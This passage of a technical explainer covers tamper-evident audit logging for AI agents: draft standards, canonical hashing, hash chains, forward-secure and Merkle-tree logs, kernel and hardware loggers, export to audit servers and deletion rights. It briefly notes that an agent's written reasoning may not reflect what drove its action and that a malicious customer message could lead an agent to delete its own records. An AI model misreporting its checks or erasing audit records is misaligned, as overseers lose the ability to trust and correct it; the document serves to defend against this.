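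| Birkholz and colleagues' Verifiable Agent Conversations | JSON or CBOR, signed envelope | Full arguments and results, model version | An entry type for policy verdicts | Individual draft, February 2026 |
| Kühlewind and Birkholz's delegation architecture | JSON examples, final encoding open | Delegation chain, permissions and their changes | Arguments and result | Individual draft, September 2026 |
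| OpenTelemetry's generative AI conventions | Monitoring data, no tamper evidence | Model, tool, timing | Policy version, verdict and approver | Still in development in 2025 |

For now, an operator should worry more about what each record contains than about its format. When a standard arrives, a short script can rename the fields, but it can't fill in missing information such as who approved an action.

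Claims that a format satisfies the law also need checking. Sharif's draft includes a checklist for Article 12 of the AI Act, which requires a biometric system to log the reference database it searched and the input data that led to a match. The checklist matches the first requirement to the names of the agent and the model, which do not identify a database. It matches the second to a cryptographic fingerprint, from which nobody can recover a face. The draft also wrongly describes ISO/IEC 24970, a standard on logging, as a standard on the life cycle of AI systems.

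### Should the log include the model's reasoning?

Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they act, and the drafts differ on how much of it to record. Birkholz and colleagues store the text where it is available, citing payment card industry guidance that logs should, where possible, let an auditor examine the reasoning behind an output. Sharif allows only a fingerprint of the text to be stored. Kühlewind and Birkholz would include the reasoning "where exposed by the model", since some providers withhold the full text.

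Recording an agent's reasoning can save investigators a lot of time. If the agent's reasoning before the €740 request included the sentence "the customer says a manager has already agreed", engineers would know at once to look for a misleading claim in the customer's message. Birkholz and colleagues also want reviewers to be able to spot mismatches between an agent's reasoning and its actions.

The model's reasoning is generated text, and it may leave out whatever actually led to the action. A line such as "I have checked the limit" is not evidence that any check took place. The same caution applies to two optional fields in Sharif's format, the agent's own risk score and its confidence. Reasoning also tends to repeat customers' private details, and it can be many times longer than the action it precedes.

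The model's reasoning is best kept in a separate store with tighter access and a shorter retention period, labelled as model output, with its hash in the audit record. Auditors should then be able to check every rule without the reasoning, using the arguments, the verdict and the approval. The hash is useful only while someone still has a copy of the text; after that, it shows only that some text once existed.

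### The IETF has not taken up agent auditing

Competing drafts usually converge when the IETF forms a working group, which adopts one text and revises it in public. In May 2026, Kühlewind, Birkholz and Microsoft's Pam Dingle asked for a session to set up such a group in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026). The group would have defined a common data model for audit records and a way to pass identifying information from one service to the next, for example in web request headers.

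The IETF declined the request on 6 July 2026, according to the public history of Kühlewind's proposal, which gives no reason. The sessions planned for that month's meeting did include one on how agents and other software find one another (IETF, 2026).

Kühlewind and Birkholz published a revised architecture on 7 September, but it was still an individual draft, meaning no working group had adopted it. In May, Sato (2026) proposed another format in *The Governance Audit Record (GAR) for Agentic AI Systems*, with five types of audit and a package of evidence for regulators. That version was due to lapse on 24 November. The existence of a draft therefore does not show that the industry has agreed on a format, even if the header reads "Standards Track". That label only gives the status the author hopes the draft will reach.

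### Canonical form

Any format that relies on fingerprints has to deal with a problem of spelling. These two lines of JSON have the same meaning:

```json
{"amount":740,"currency":"EUR"}
{ "currency": "EUR", "amount": 740.0 }
```

A hash function works on bytes, though, so the two lines have different fingerprints. The second has extra spaces, a different field order, and a decimal point in its number. Databases often reorder fields or remove spaces when they store JSON. An auditor who then recomputed the fingerprint would find a mismatch and suspect tampering, although nobody had changed the record's meaning.

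The remedy is a canonical form, a set of rules that gives every value exactly one spelling. For JSON, the usual choice is RFC 8785, which the IETF's publication series has carried since 2020. It removes spaces between elements, sorts field names by character code, and prescribes one way to write each number and each special character. Applied to either line above, it produces the first. Sharif's format requires it. To link record N to the record before it, a program puts record N−1 into canonical form, computes the SHA-256 hash, and stores the result in record N:

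prev_hash(N) = hex(SHA-256(JCS(record(N−1))))

Here "JCS" means the canonical form, and "hex" means writing the 32-byte result as 64 characters. According to Sharif, converting a record to canonical form takes about 0.1 milliseconds, and hashing it takes about 0.01 milliseconds.

CBOR, a binary format, has the same problem. A program can store the number 740 in three, five or nine bytes. Deterministic CBOR, defined in the format's specification, requires the shortest version. It also sorts field names by their encoded bytes and requires each list or text to begin with its length, where ordinary CBOR also allows an end marker instead.

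These rules standardise formatting, but they don't convert equivalent values to a single form. The times 10:42Z and 11:42+01:00 are the same moment but different text, so they give different fingerprints. So do the number 740 and the text "740.00". Verifiable Agent Conversations accepts times either as text or as a count of milliseconds, so two programs could both follow the draft and still produce different fingerprints for the same event. This does no harm if nobody alters a record after it is written, but a converter that later reformats timestamps will invalidate the fingerprint of every record it changes.

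Large numbers create a more serious problem. RFC 8785 treats all numbers as JavaScript floating-point values, which cannot represent every whole number above about nine quadrillion. The account numbers 9007199254740992 and 9007199254740993 would both become 9007199254740992, so someone could swap one account for the other without changing the fingerprint. Records should therefore store long identifiers as text. They should also store sums of money as text, as the four refund records do, because programs can otherwise round them.

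Operators can avoid most of this by keeping the exact bytes that the writer hashed or signed. In the signed envelope of Birkholz and colleagues, for example, the signature covers the conversation as a fixed block of bytes. The archive must then keep that block as well as any searchable copy, because a database that stores only the separate fields may be unable to rebuild the original bytes.

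## How can a change to a stored record be detected?

Anyone who edits a record can also replace a fingerprint stored beside it. The usual first improvement is to make each fingerprint depend on all the earlier records as well, so that changing one record means the fingerprints of later records no longer match.

### Hash chains

A hash chain computes a value for each record from the record itself and the value before it:

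c(i) = H(c(i−1) ‖ r(i))

Here H is a hash function such as SHA-256, ‖ means joining two strings end to end, and c(0) is a fixed starting value. The four refund records are the agent's request for €740 (r1), the limit check's refusal (r2), the supervisor's approval of €620 (r3) and the harness's crash (r4). In this example, someone later changes the verdict in r2 from "refused" to "allowed". The table uses invented four-character hash values in place of real ones, which have 64 characters.

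| Record | How to compute its chain value | Original value | Value after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| r1 | H(c(0) ‖ r1) | 7b1e | 7b1e |
| r2 | H(c(1) ‖ r2) | e04c | 95d2 |
| r3 | H(c(2) ‖ r3) | 1fa8 | c36b |
| r4 | H(c(3) ‖ r4) | d977 | 20e1 |

An auditor who recomputes the chain gets 95d2 for r2 but finds e04c in the log. If the forger has also overwritten e04c with 95d2, the mismatch appears at r3 instead, because its stored value was computed from e04c.

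However, the forger can keep recomputing hashes to the end of the chain, because hashing needs no secret. Once they have replaced the last three values, the chain is consistent again. At the speeds Sharif gives for the Agent Audit Trail format, recomputing the hashes for a full day's 200,000 records at the shop would take about 22 seconds.

Deleting records from the end of the chain is even easier. If the forger deletes r4 and its value, the first three records still form a valid chain, and the record of the crash is gone. In Sharif's format, the newest record has no fingerprint until the next one is added. Unless the program also signs the newest record, anyone can edit it without altering the chain.

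Both forgeries fail if an auditor has kept a copy of the last value, d977, where the forger can't reach it. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that approves or refuses AI agents' tool calls and adds each decision to a hash chain. Kodathala concedes that if someone with full privileges rewrites the whole database, an auditor can detect it only with a chain value stored outside the database.

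### Forward security

Some machines, such as offline laptops, can't send chain values out for hours or days. They can protect the chain with message authentication codes, but an intruder who takes over the machine will find the secret key in its memory and can then forge every record back to the first.

The solution is to use a new key for each record and destroy the old one. In 1997 the cryptographers Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee defined the goal, which they called forward integrity. An intruder who learns everything on the machine at the moment of the break-in should be unable to insert, alter, delete or reorder earlier records without detection.

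The best-known construction dates from 1998 and comes from Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*. The logging machine and a trusted machine elsewhere first agree on a secret key, A(0). For each record j, the logging machine then computes three values:

- Y(j) = H(Y(j−1), E(j), W(j)), the chain value, where E(j) is the encrypted content and W(j) is the type of record
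- Z(j) = MAC(A(j), Y(j)), the authentication code
- A(j+1) = H("Increment Hash", A(j)), the key for the next record

It then overwrites A(j) with A(j+1). The new key does not reveal the old one, because nobody knows a practical way to reverse a hash function.

Key A(1) protected r1, A(2) protected r2, and so on, so if an intruder takes over the shop's machine just after it has written r4, the machine holds A(5). To change the verdict in r2, the intruder would need new codes for r2, r3 and r4, which require A(2), A(3) and A(4), and the shop's machine no longer has those keys. The trusted machine still has the starting key, so it can derive every later key and check every code.

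Schneier and Kelsey note that an intruder who gains control before the machine has replaced the key can still forge the most recent record.

Their scheme also detects when the end of a log is missing. When a log is complete, the machine writes a closing record and erases the last key. An intruder who deletes r4 cannot write a closing record in its place, because that requires A(4), so the log ends without one. A log also ends this way when the machine crashes. Ahmad, Lee and Peinado (2022) point out in *HARDLOG* that crashes are common and that existing tamper-evident systems often raise false alarms after them. Administrators who see many such alarms may come to ignore a real one.

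### A running code that resists truncation

Storing an authentication code with every record can let an intruder delete the latest records without detection. The intruder presents the code stored with the last remaining record as the current code, and the shortened log passes the check. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) describes this weakness in KennyLoggings, a logger from 2020.

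Their own logger, Nitro, keeps one running code, T, for the whole log:

T(i) = T(i−1) ⊕ G(K(i), r(i))

G is an authentication code, K(i) is a key used only once, and ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit so that combining with the same string again undoes the operation. After the four refund records, the machine holds T(4). To hide r4, an intruder must present T(3), which requires removing r4's contribution from T(4). Computing that contribution requires K(4), which the machine has already overwritten.

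Nitro also saves the running code to disk from time to time, so that an auditor who finds a mismatch can tell which part of the log is intact. It encrypts the saved codes because an intruder could otherwise use one as T(3).

Zhao and colleagues test such designs against a formal definition written as a game. The attacker receives the final code, all the encrypted saved codes, and the key and internal state at the moment of the break-in. The attacker wins by producing a log that changes or drops an earlier record and still matches its code. An attacker can win every time against KennyLoggings, but has to break the underlying cryptography or guess the code to win against Nitro's construction. The code has 64 bits in the prototype, so a guess has about a 1 in 18 quintillion chance of being right.

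### Who holds the starting key?

An auditor who can check these codes can also forge them, because both tasks use the same shared key. Yavuz, Ning and Reiter therefore object that such schemes don't allow public checking, for example in financial audits.

Forward-secure signatures remove this difficulty. The private key changes after each record or period, as before, while the public key, which can only check signatures, stays the same. In a message quoted in Travis H.'s *Interesting bit of a quote* (2006), John Kelsey considered signatures far more practical than shared keys and credited Jason Holt with the extension. Signatures take more computation than authentication codes, for both the logging machine and the auditor. Yavuz and colleagues designed a scheme in which checking a log takes a small, fixed number of computationally heavy operations, however many records it contains.

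Forward security is already in use. According to Ghaf's *Forward Secure Sealing*, the Ghaf computing platform seals its audit logs with an evolving key at intervals that the administrator sets. A longer interval saves work but leaves more of the newest records unsealed.

All these schemes protect earlier records from someone who breaks in later, but they do much less against an operator who was dishonest from the start. If the operator generates the starting key and keeps a secret copy, it can derive every later key and rewrite the whole log, even if its software erases old keys. An outside auditor who doubts the operator needs a method that doesn't depend on trusting the logging machine.

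### Merkle trees and inclusion proofs

*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) assumes that the logger is untrusted from the first record and requires it to keep proving to auditors that it has changed nothing. With a hash chain, these proofs are very long, because an auditor checking an old record against the latest chain value needs every record in between.

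A Merkle tree shortens them by hashing records in pairs, then pairs of pairs, up to a single root:

```
             R4
           /    \
        h12      h34
        /  \     /  \
      h1   h2  h3   h4
      |    |    |    |
      r1   r2  r3   r4
```

In Crosby and Wallach's version, h2 is H(0 ‖ r2) and h12 is H(1 ‖ h1 ‖ h2). The leading 0 or 1 prevents anyone from presenting a pair of hashes as a record. The root R4 depends on all four records, so it can serve as a checkpoint for the whole log.

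An auditor who holds R4 can use an inclusion proof to check whether the refusal, r2, is in the log. The operator sends r2, h1 and h34. The auditor hashes r2 to get h2, combines it with h1 to get h12, combines that with h34, and compares the result with R4. If they match, r2 is in the log that R4 commits to. The auditor doesn't need to see the other three records.

Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to the proof. Starting from one record, twenty doublings give 1,048,576 records, so the proof for a log of a million records needs about 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. With a hash chain, the auditor would need the fingerprints of half a million later records on average, or about 16 megabytes.

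### Consistency proofs

An inclusion proof shows that a record is in one version of the log. The operator might still rewrite the log and publish a new root. An auditor who has kept an old root can catch this by demanding a consistency proof, which shows that the new log begins with exactly the records in the old one.

Suppose the auditor saved the root R3 when the log held only r1, r2 and r3. The log now has eight records and the root R8. The operator sends the hashes h12, h3, h4 and h58, where h58 covers records five to eight. The auditor can rebuild R3 from h12 and h3, with an empty slot in the fourth place. Combining the same two hashes with h4 and h58 should give R8.

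If someone changed r2 in the meantime, h12 changed as well. The old h12 reproduces only R3 and the new one only R8. The operator has to send a single value for both calculations, so the proof fails. For a log of a million records, a consistency proof needs at most about 40 hashes, or 1,280 bytes.

Such proofs protect the log only if somebody asks for them. Crosby and Wallach argue that an operator who knows nobody will check a certain root can tamper with the records behind it undetected. Auditors may check roots at random, as long as the operator can't predict which ones they will skip. They also have to compare roots, since an operator who has forked the log can give each reader a root that looks valid on its own.

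### Proving that a search result is complete

Crosby and Wallach extended the tree to support searches as well. Each node carries a short summary of the records below it, and the hashes cover these summaries. In a log of refunds, the summary might be the largest amount. An auditor who asks for every refund above €500 receives the matching records, plus a summary and a hash for each branch the operator left out. If every omitted branch has a maximum of €500 or less, the auditor knows that no refund above €500 in the log is missing from the answer.

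The operator must choose the summaries when it sets up the log, so it can't add a new kind of search to old records later. The proof also covers only refunds that reached the log with the correct amount.

### From the 2009 prototype to agent logs

Speed is no longer a good reason to avoid Merkle trees. Crosby and Wallach's prototype handled a log of 80 million system messages on one core of an ordinary desktop processor of the time. It added 1,750 records a second and signed a new root for each. Signing took 83 per cent of the time, and without it the rate rose to 10,500 a second. The shop's 200,000 records a day average fewer than three a second.

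The prototype was slow to retrieve old records. It produced 8,600 inclusion proofs a second for recent records, which were still in memory, but only 32 a second for records scattered across the disk. The tree took up 13.6 gigabytes, nearly as much as the 14 gigabytes of messages it protected.

Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder for AI agents uses a hash chain to fix the order of events and a Merkle tree to cover each batch, called an epoch. It links the batches with R(t) = H(M(t) ‖ R(t−1)), where M(t) is the root of the current batch's tree and R(t−1) is the previous batch's value. If someone deletes a whole batch, the next batch's stored value no longer matches the recomputed one. The complete system typically adds about 48 microseconds to each event.

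### The gap between an event and its protection

A record is protected only after it is added to the chain or the tree. Before that, it usually waits in a queue in the machine's memory, where an intruder with full control can alter or remove it. *Logging to the Danger Zone*, the 2020 paper that introduced KennyLoggings, drew attention to this gap in system logs.

Most measurements of the gap concern the kernel, the core of an operating system. Programs use system calls to have the kernel open files, start other programs or send data. When an AI agent runs a command, its harness may write one record for the command, while a logger in the kernel writes one for each system call the command makes.

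In *Sealing the Window*, Mishra and Sekar compared how long log records stay exposed to tampering with how long an attack takes. They tested published attacks that give an ordinary user full control of a Linux machine. The three fastest took 8 to 15 milliseconds to gain control and stop the logger. Under heavy load, the standard Linux logger, auditd, left records exposed for one to ten seconds, so an intruder could have erased the records of the break-in.

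A faster logger, eAudit, left records exposed for around 100 milliseconds on a busy machine but for nearly ten seconds, on average, on a nearly idle one. Each processor core collected records in its own buffer, and only that core checked whether the buffer was due to be emptied, which it did not do while idle. This could matter for AI agents because a machine running one may be nearly idle while waiting for the model's reply.

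Mishra and Sekar's own logger, WinSeal, lets active cores and a small background program empty the buffers of idle cores, and sends the records to a remote server immediately. This cuts the gap to between 0.7 and 5 milliseconds, with peaks below 10. The fastest attack took 8 milliseconds, so the margin is small, and Mishra and Sekar accept that faster attacks may exist.

### Authentication codes inside the kernel

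A logger can also compute an authentication code inside the kernel as soon as the event occurs, before the record joins the queue. An intruder who later gains control can delete the record but cannot alter it without detection.

Early versions of this idea were slow on busy machines. KennyLoggings and its successor QuickLog2 computed their codes one after another, so extra processor cores had to wait. Mishra and Sekar found that the two systems made test programs take roughly six to ten times as long on one core, and about thirty times as long on eight. The original papers had reported slowdowns of around 10 per cent. Mishra and Sekar got similar figures with the same light workloads, one of which produced only 4,000 events a second. Published slowdowns are therefore hard to interpret without the event rate.

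Overloaded loggers also lose records. In Zhao and colleagues' stress tests, QuickLog2 lost 31 to 98 per cent of its log data, while Nitro lost at most 2.2 per cent. Nitro gives each processor core its own key and running code, so the cores can work in parallel. It was 10 to 25 times more efficient than existing loggers under stress and 2 to 10 times more efficient in everyday use.

In KennyLoggings and QuickLog2, a lost record makes it impossible to verify the records after it, because the auditor no longer knows which key belongs to which record. WinSeal avoids this by numbering the records and choosing each key by its record's number. The auditor can still check the remaining records, and a gap in the numbers shows that something is missing, but not why. An attacker might overload the machine to make it drop the records of an attack, so administrators have to decide whether to treat every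 gap as suspicious.

Nitro and WinSeal run on standard Linux through eBPF, a feature that lets administrators load small, automatically checked programs into the kernel without rebuilding it. KennyLoggings and QuickLog2 each require a modified version of one old kernel.

### Hardware-backed loggers

Codes in the kernel make tampering with an audit trail detectable, but an intruder can still wipe the disk. The auditor would then know that something had happened but have no records to explain it. Hardware-backed loggers try to keep the records themselves out of an intruder's reach.

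The simplest design writes each record to a protected device before allowing the event to proceed. This is too slow for most machines because every transfer adds a fixed delay, however small the record. A busy computer can produce hundreds of thousands of records a second, but Ahmad and colleagues measured a USB 3.0 connection that carried only about 12,000 blocks of 512 bytes a second when it sent them one at a time. The same connection carried 489,000 a second when it sent them in large groups.

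The prototype of the HardLog system stores records on a small separate computer, attached by USB, that accepts new records but does not let the main machine change old ones. Before a critical event, such as starting a program or changing a user's permissions, HardLog makes the main machine wait until all earlier records are on the device. Critical events are rare, so these waits barely slow the machine. Records of other events reach the device within 15 milliseconds.

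In *Rethinking System Audit Architectures for High Event Coverage and Synchronous Log Availability* (2023), Gandhi, Banerjee and colleagues consider 15 milliseconds too long, because a simple attack on their test machine took only about five. Their system, OmniLog, uses processor features to set aside a region of memory that even the kernel cannot change. Copying a record there is fast enough to do before every system call, and a protected component later moves the records to permanent storage. *The HitchHiker's Guide to High-Assurance System Observability Protection with Efficient Permission Switches* (2024) takes a related approach on Arm processors, changing the access permissions of the memory that holds the records.

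| Logger | Main protection | How long a record can be altered or deleted | Reported slowdown | Requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nitro | Authentication codes in the kernel | Deletion possible until a copy leaves the machine, but detectable | Much lower than QuickLog2's | Standard Linux |
| WinSeal | Rapid transfer, with optional codes | Usually 0.7 to 5 milliseconds | 9.5%, or 15% with codes | Standard Linux and a remote server |
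| HardLog | Separate storage device | Up to 15 milliseconds, but no delay at critical events | 6.3% | Extra device and a modified kernel |
| OmniLog | Isolated memory | No delay | 3.2% to 3.6% | Suitable processor and special system software |

The slowdowns were measured on different machines and workloads, so they can't be used to rank the four systems. An operator who runs agents on rented cloud machines may care more about the last column, because attaching a device or changing the kernel is often impossible on those machines.

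Gandhi and colleagues also measured how much of an attack would be logged, by comparing 164 published attacks on the Linux kernel with seven sets of logging rules taken from security standards, a commercial product and earlier research. On average, the best set covered only 15.4 per cent of the system calls in an attack. Five of the sets would have recorded nothing for more than 40 per cent of the attacks. OmniLog therefore logs every system call.

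### Records written after a full compromise

None of these methods ensures that a record is true if an intruder already controls the machine that writes it. The intruder in the refund example, who now holds the key A(5), could write that supervisor-17 had approved the full €740. This false record would have a valid code, a correct place in the hash chain and a valid inclusion proof. Schneier and Kelsey stated this limit in 1998, and Gandhi and colleagues call all records written after the compromise "worthless".

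Investigators therefore have to work out when the break-in happened to know which records to trust. The best evidence is usually in the last few records before the intruder took control, which are also the most exposed in the gap. If those records are missing, an investigator may accept a forged approval because nothing shows that the intruder already controlled the machine. Shortening the gap from ten seconds to a few milliseconds makes that mistake much less likely.

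The limit is harder to deal with when the operator is the suspect, because a harness built to write false records does so from the first day, and there is no break-in whose date would mark when the false records began.

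## How do records reach an external audit server, and what happens when they cannot?

A dishonest operator can write false records from the first day, but lying is much easier after an incident, when the operator knows what investigators are looking for. If the system sends each record to an external server within a second, the operator has to falsify it before knowing what will need to be hidden.

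A copy on an external audit server also survives if the records on the shop's own machine are deleted, whereas authentication codes and hash chains on that machine can only reveal the deletion. Suppose the server receives r2, the limit check's refusal, at 10:42:08. If an intruder takes over the shop's machine at 10:50 and erases its whole disk, the server will still have r2.

The server should add its own timestamp to every record on arrival. The timestamp already in r2 is 10:42:07. If r2 arrived a second later, nobody had more than that second to alter it, but if it arrived at 15:00, someone could have written it at any time before then.

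NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), the standard American list of security measures, includes a control for high-impact systems that requires organisations to store audit records on a physically different system, so that a break-in on the first system does not also compromise its records. The control, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AU-9(2) Store On Separate Physical Systems Or Components*, lets each organisation decide how often to do this. FedRAMP, the US programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies, requires copies at least weekly at its High level, according to Cloudaware's *AU-9(2) Store on Separate Physical Systems or Components (H)*. A weekly copy protects old records well, but an intruder can stop a logger within milliseconds, so the records of a break-in would probably be gone before the next copy.

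### Five steps from the event to the archive

A reliable export works roughly as follows:

1. The component that saw the event writes a record and gives it the next number in a sequence.
2. A forwarding program puts the record in a buffer, a queue on the local disk.
3. The forwarder sends the record to the audit server over an encrypted connection on which both machines have proved their identity.
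4. The server writes the record to its own disk and then replies with an acknowledgement, such as "I have everything up to number 4". Only now may the forwarder delete its copy.
5. The server moves the record to storage that allows no changes.

Records are numbered first so that any later loss leaves a gap in the sequence. The buffer should be on disk because a crash erases a queue held in memory, and r4 in the refund example records such a crash. The server must save a record before acknowledging it, since a power cut could otherwise destroy the record after the forwarder had deleted its copy. If an acknowledgement is lost, the forwarder sends the record again and the server recognises the duplicate by its number.

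The 2024 ISO/IEC draft of the current edition of the Common Criteria lets a product keep its audit data locally or send them to an outside machine over a "trusted channel", a connection that identifies both ends and protects the data on the way. NIAP, the US body that oversees Common Criteria evaluations, sets more detailed requirements for servers, desktops and laptops in its *Protection Profile for General-Purpose Computing Platforms* (2026). If a product sends its audit data over a network, an evaluator must watch the traffic, confirm that it is unreadable and check that the audit server received it. The product's manual must also explain whether the product sends records continuously or in batches, and what happens when the connection fails.

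### Syslog over TLS

Most operators can use an existing protocol for the third step. *Transport Layer Security (TLS) Transport Mapping for Syslog* (Miao, Ma and Salowey, 2009) defines how to send syslog messages through TLS, the encryption that also protects web pages. TLS prevents outsiders from reading or changing messages in transit. If the two machines check each other's certificates, as the standard recommends, TLS also prevents a stranger from posing as either of them. RFC 9662 later updated the standard.

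The protection covers one connection at a time. Large organisations often pass their logs through relays, which decrypt each message and encrypt it again. An intruder on a relay could therefore change "refused" to "allowed" in r2, and both connections would still look secure. The certificate also identifies only the machine that opened the connection, which may differ from the machine named in the message.

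The standard has no acknowledgements of the kind described in step 4. The underlying network protocol, TCP, resends lost data but cannot confirm that the receiving logging program processed a message. Miao and colleagues warn that if the connection breaks, the sender cannot always determine which messages got through. Operators who need that certainty can use a protocol with its own acknowledgements, such as RELP, which the common logging program rsyslog supports.

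### Signed syslog

A relay cannot alter a message undetected if the original sender has signed it. In Kelsey, Callas and Clemm's *Signed Syslog Messages* (2010), the sender regularly adds a message called a signature block. The sender signs this block, which contains the hashes of a batch of earlier messages, the number of the first message and the size of the batch.

Suppose a block covers messages 1 to 4, the four refund records, but the server has only 1, 2 and 4. A reviewer can see that message 3, the supervisor's approval, is missing. The reviewer also has its hash, so if someone later finds a copy of r3 on the shop's disk, the reviewer can check whether it matches the original.

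The blocks are numbered too, so a reviewer can also detect the loss of a whole block. Another number goes up each time the sender restarts and begins numbering messages from 1 again. Without it, a reviewer might confuse the new messages with old ones that an attacker had recorded and resent.

Signing in batches saves computation but delays the signatures. Kelsey and colleagues give one example configuration that signs messages within five minutes and another that waits at most 30 seconds. An intruder who takes over the shop's machine during that interval controls the signing key and can leave r2 out of the next block. But the server already has r2, and a reviewer should be suspicious of a refusal without a signature.

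### How a server notices that records are missing

The server can detect a gap in the record numbers only when a later record arrives. If an intruder cuts the connection after record 4, the server receives nothing more, just as it would if there were nothing to log. The "still running" records that reveal a crashed logger, often called heartbeats, also help here, especially if each one includes the number of the latest record. If a heartbeat gives that number as 6 and the server has only records 1 to 4, it requests records 5 and 6.

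| Signal | Who notices the problem | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence numbers | The server | Records lost between two that arrived | Records lost at the end |
| Heartbeats with the latest number | The server | A dead connection, or lost records at the end | An intruder who suppresses records but keeps the heartbeats going |
| Acknowledgements | The sender | Records that the server failed to store | A sender that never tried to send them |

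None of the three signals reveals an event that never received a number, and no transport protocol can solve this completeness problem.

### How large should the buffer be?

Suppose an AI system much busier than the shop's writes 200 records a second, each of one kilobyte. A one-hour outage produces

200 records/s × 3,600 s = 720,000 records, or 720 megabytes.

A buffer of 720 megabytes fits easily on any modern disk. If the connection fails on Friday evening and stays down for 60 hours, the buffer needs about 43 gigabytes, which is still cheap. The operator should plan for a higher record rate than normal, because failures often produce extra errors and retries. At three times the normal rate, 720 megabytes lasts 20 minutes instead of an hour.

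When the connection returns, the forwarder sends the backlog while the system keeps producing new records. If the server can accept 1,000 records a second and new records use 200 of those, the other 800 are available for the backlog, which clears in 15 minutes. If the server can accept only 250, that leaves 50 a second for the backlog, which then takes four hours to clear. An intruder can still reach the waiting records, so a slow server prolongs the risk well beyond the outage.

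The machine could reduce this danger by sending the latest value of its hash chain every minute over a backup connection, such as a mobile phone network. An intruder could still destroy the waiting records, but any change to records covered by the last value sent would be detectable.

Warnings also need to come early. If the system alerts staff when the one-hour buffer is three-quarters full, they have 15 minutes to repair the connection. An alert at the first missed acknowledgement gives them almost the whole hour.

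### Stop, continue or drop records?

A long enough outage fills any buffer. ISO/IEC offer three main responses to full storage: ignore new events, prevent the events from happening, or overwrite the oldest records. They warn that ignoring events keeps the product available but lets people act without being recorded or held accountable. If the product prevents events, it must make an exception for an authorised user with special rights, or nobody could reset it.

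An attacker can exploit each of these choices. If the system overwrites its oldest records, a script that generates 10,000 meaningless records a second will replace everything in the one-hour buffer in 72 seconds. If it ignores new events, the attacker can fill the disk first and then act without being recorded. If it stops, anyone who can cut the connection to the audit server can shut down the business. The best choice depends on whether an unrecorded action or a stopped system would do more harm.

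For a payment agent, an unrecorded payment is usually worse than a delayed one. The shop could have its payment tool wait for the audit server to acknowledge each refund request before sending money, which would normally add only a fraction of a second. During an outage, the agent could still answer questions and look up orders while refunds wait in a queue. Most customers will accept a refund that arrives an hour late. Payments already under way should finish, with their results saved in the local buffer, because interrupting them could leave the shop unsure whether it had paid.

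A medical device that is treating someone should normally keep running when it cannot reach the audit server. Stopping an insulin pump whenever it lost its connection would be more dangerous than most of the faults the log is meant to record. The pump needs a large buffer and an alarm for staff. A pump that writes one kilobyte a second produces about 86 megabytes a day, so a 32-gigabyte memory card holds roughly a year of records. If the card does fill up, the pump should overwrite routine readings first and keep dose changes and alarms for as long as possible. A hospital can switch off an AI system that sorts non-urgent scans, because radiologists can do the sorting for an afternoon.

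A chatbot that only answers general questions can keep running and drop records once its buffer is full. It should keep numbering all records, including the dropped ones, and later log how many it dropped and when, so that an auditor does not mistake an outage for a period without activity. If the chatbot can also issue refunds, those refunds must follow the stricter rule for payment agents.

### What NIST's controls require

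NIST lets organisations decide most of what happens when logging fails. Its control, reproduced in CSF Tools' *AU-5*, requires an alert to named people or roles within a set time, followed by any further actions the organisation has chosen. Examples include overwriting the oldest records, shutting down the system and ceasing to record, which have very different effects on an audit trail. According to the discussion reproduced by Open Security Architecture, an organisation may decide to do nothing more than send the alert.

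High-impact systems also need a warning as storage fills up, and real-time alerts for failures the organisation specifies. STIG Viewer's *AU-5(2) Real-time Alerts* defines *real-time* as within seconds or less.

myctrl.tools' *AU-5(4) Shutdown On Failure* describes a further control, under which the organisation chooses a full shutdown, a partial shutdown or a reduced mode of operation when logging fails, unless it has another way to keep logging. The shop's agent, which answers questions but holds back refunds, would be in a reduced mode. NIST does not include this control in any of its baselines, the standard sets of controls for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems. An operator can therefore meet even the high baseline with an agent that keeps making payments without recording them.

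Two Texas universities allow different responses when audit logging fails. Tarleton State University's *AU-5* requires systems either to overwrite their oldest records or to shut down. TAMU-CC's *AU-5 Response to Audit Processing Failures* also allows a system to stop recording and keep running if the information security office approves. An auditor who finds a gap in a log needs to know which rule applied, so operators should document the response they chose and record each time the system uses it.

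### Who can delete the records?

An external audit server offers little protection if the agent's machine stores a credential that can delete the server's records. An agent that can run commands can often read credentials stored on its machine, so a malicious message from a customer might be enough to make it delete records. The agent and its forwarder should therefore have credentials that can only add records. Someone who steals such a credential can still send false records, or flood the server with them, but cannot use it to delete existing records.

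"Write access" is often too broad, because many storage services treat replacing a file as writing. The permission has to exclude overwriting as well as deletion. The agent should also be unable to change the forwarder's settings, since anyone who can change the server's address can send the records somewhere else. ISO/IEC list a change in the location of remote audit storage as an event worth recording. The record of that change should go to the old server, because people are still monitoring it.

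The same separation should apply to people. Engineers who run the agent don't need permission to delete its records, and auditors don't need permission to write to them. A third person or department can manage the storage. This separation matters even more when an operator lets AI agents administer its cloud accounts, because the audit records then need an account that those agents cannot access.

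Certified products don't necessarily enforce such a separation. NIAP assume that administrators are trustworthy and, in their profile, treat any deletion by an administrator as authorised. That is reasonable for a buyer who mainly fears outside attackers, but it gives little assurance to a customer in a dispute with the operator.

Kühlewind and Birkholz want the store to be logically separate from the agent, because an agent that records itself cannot provide non-repudiation to a third party. They also describe a simpler alternative, in which each agent has its own store and sends its records to the store of the agent it is dealing with, over their existing connection. They acknowledge that this requires more trust in the operators. But if two companies later disagree about whether anyone authorised an action, each will at least have a copy of what the other's agent reported at the time.

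### Write-once storage

Write-once storage also protects records from the people who manage the server. The oldest kind is physical. NIST's guidance, reproduced in *AU-9 Protection of Audit Information*, counts recordable CDs, DVDs and Blu-ray discs as write-once, but not tapes or USB drives with a write-protection switch, because anyone can move the switch back. A standard recordable Blu-ray disc holds 25 gigabytes, or 25 days of the shop's records. Someone can still break or lose the disc, so an operator needs a second copy elsewhere.

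Cloud providers offer a similar protection in software. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails* recommends protecting AI agents' most important logs with Object Lock, a feature of Amazon's S3 storage service, in "compliance" mode. The customer sets a date for each file, and until then no user, including the account owner, can delete that version of the file or make the date earlier. A weaker "governance" mode lets users with a special permission remove the lock, so an auditor should check which mode the operator chose.

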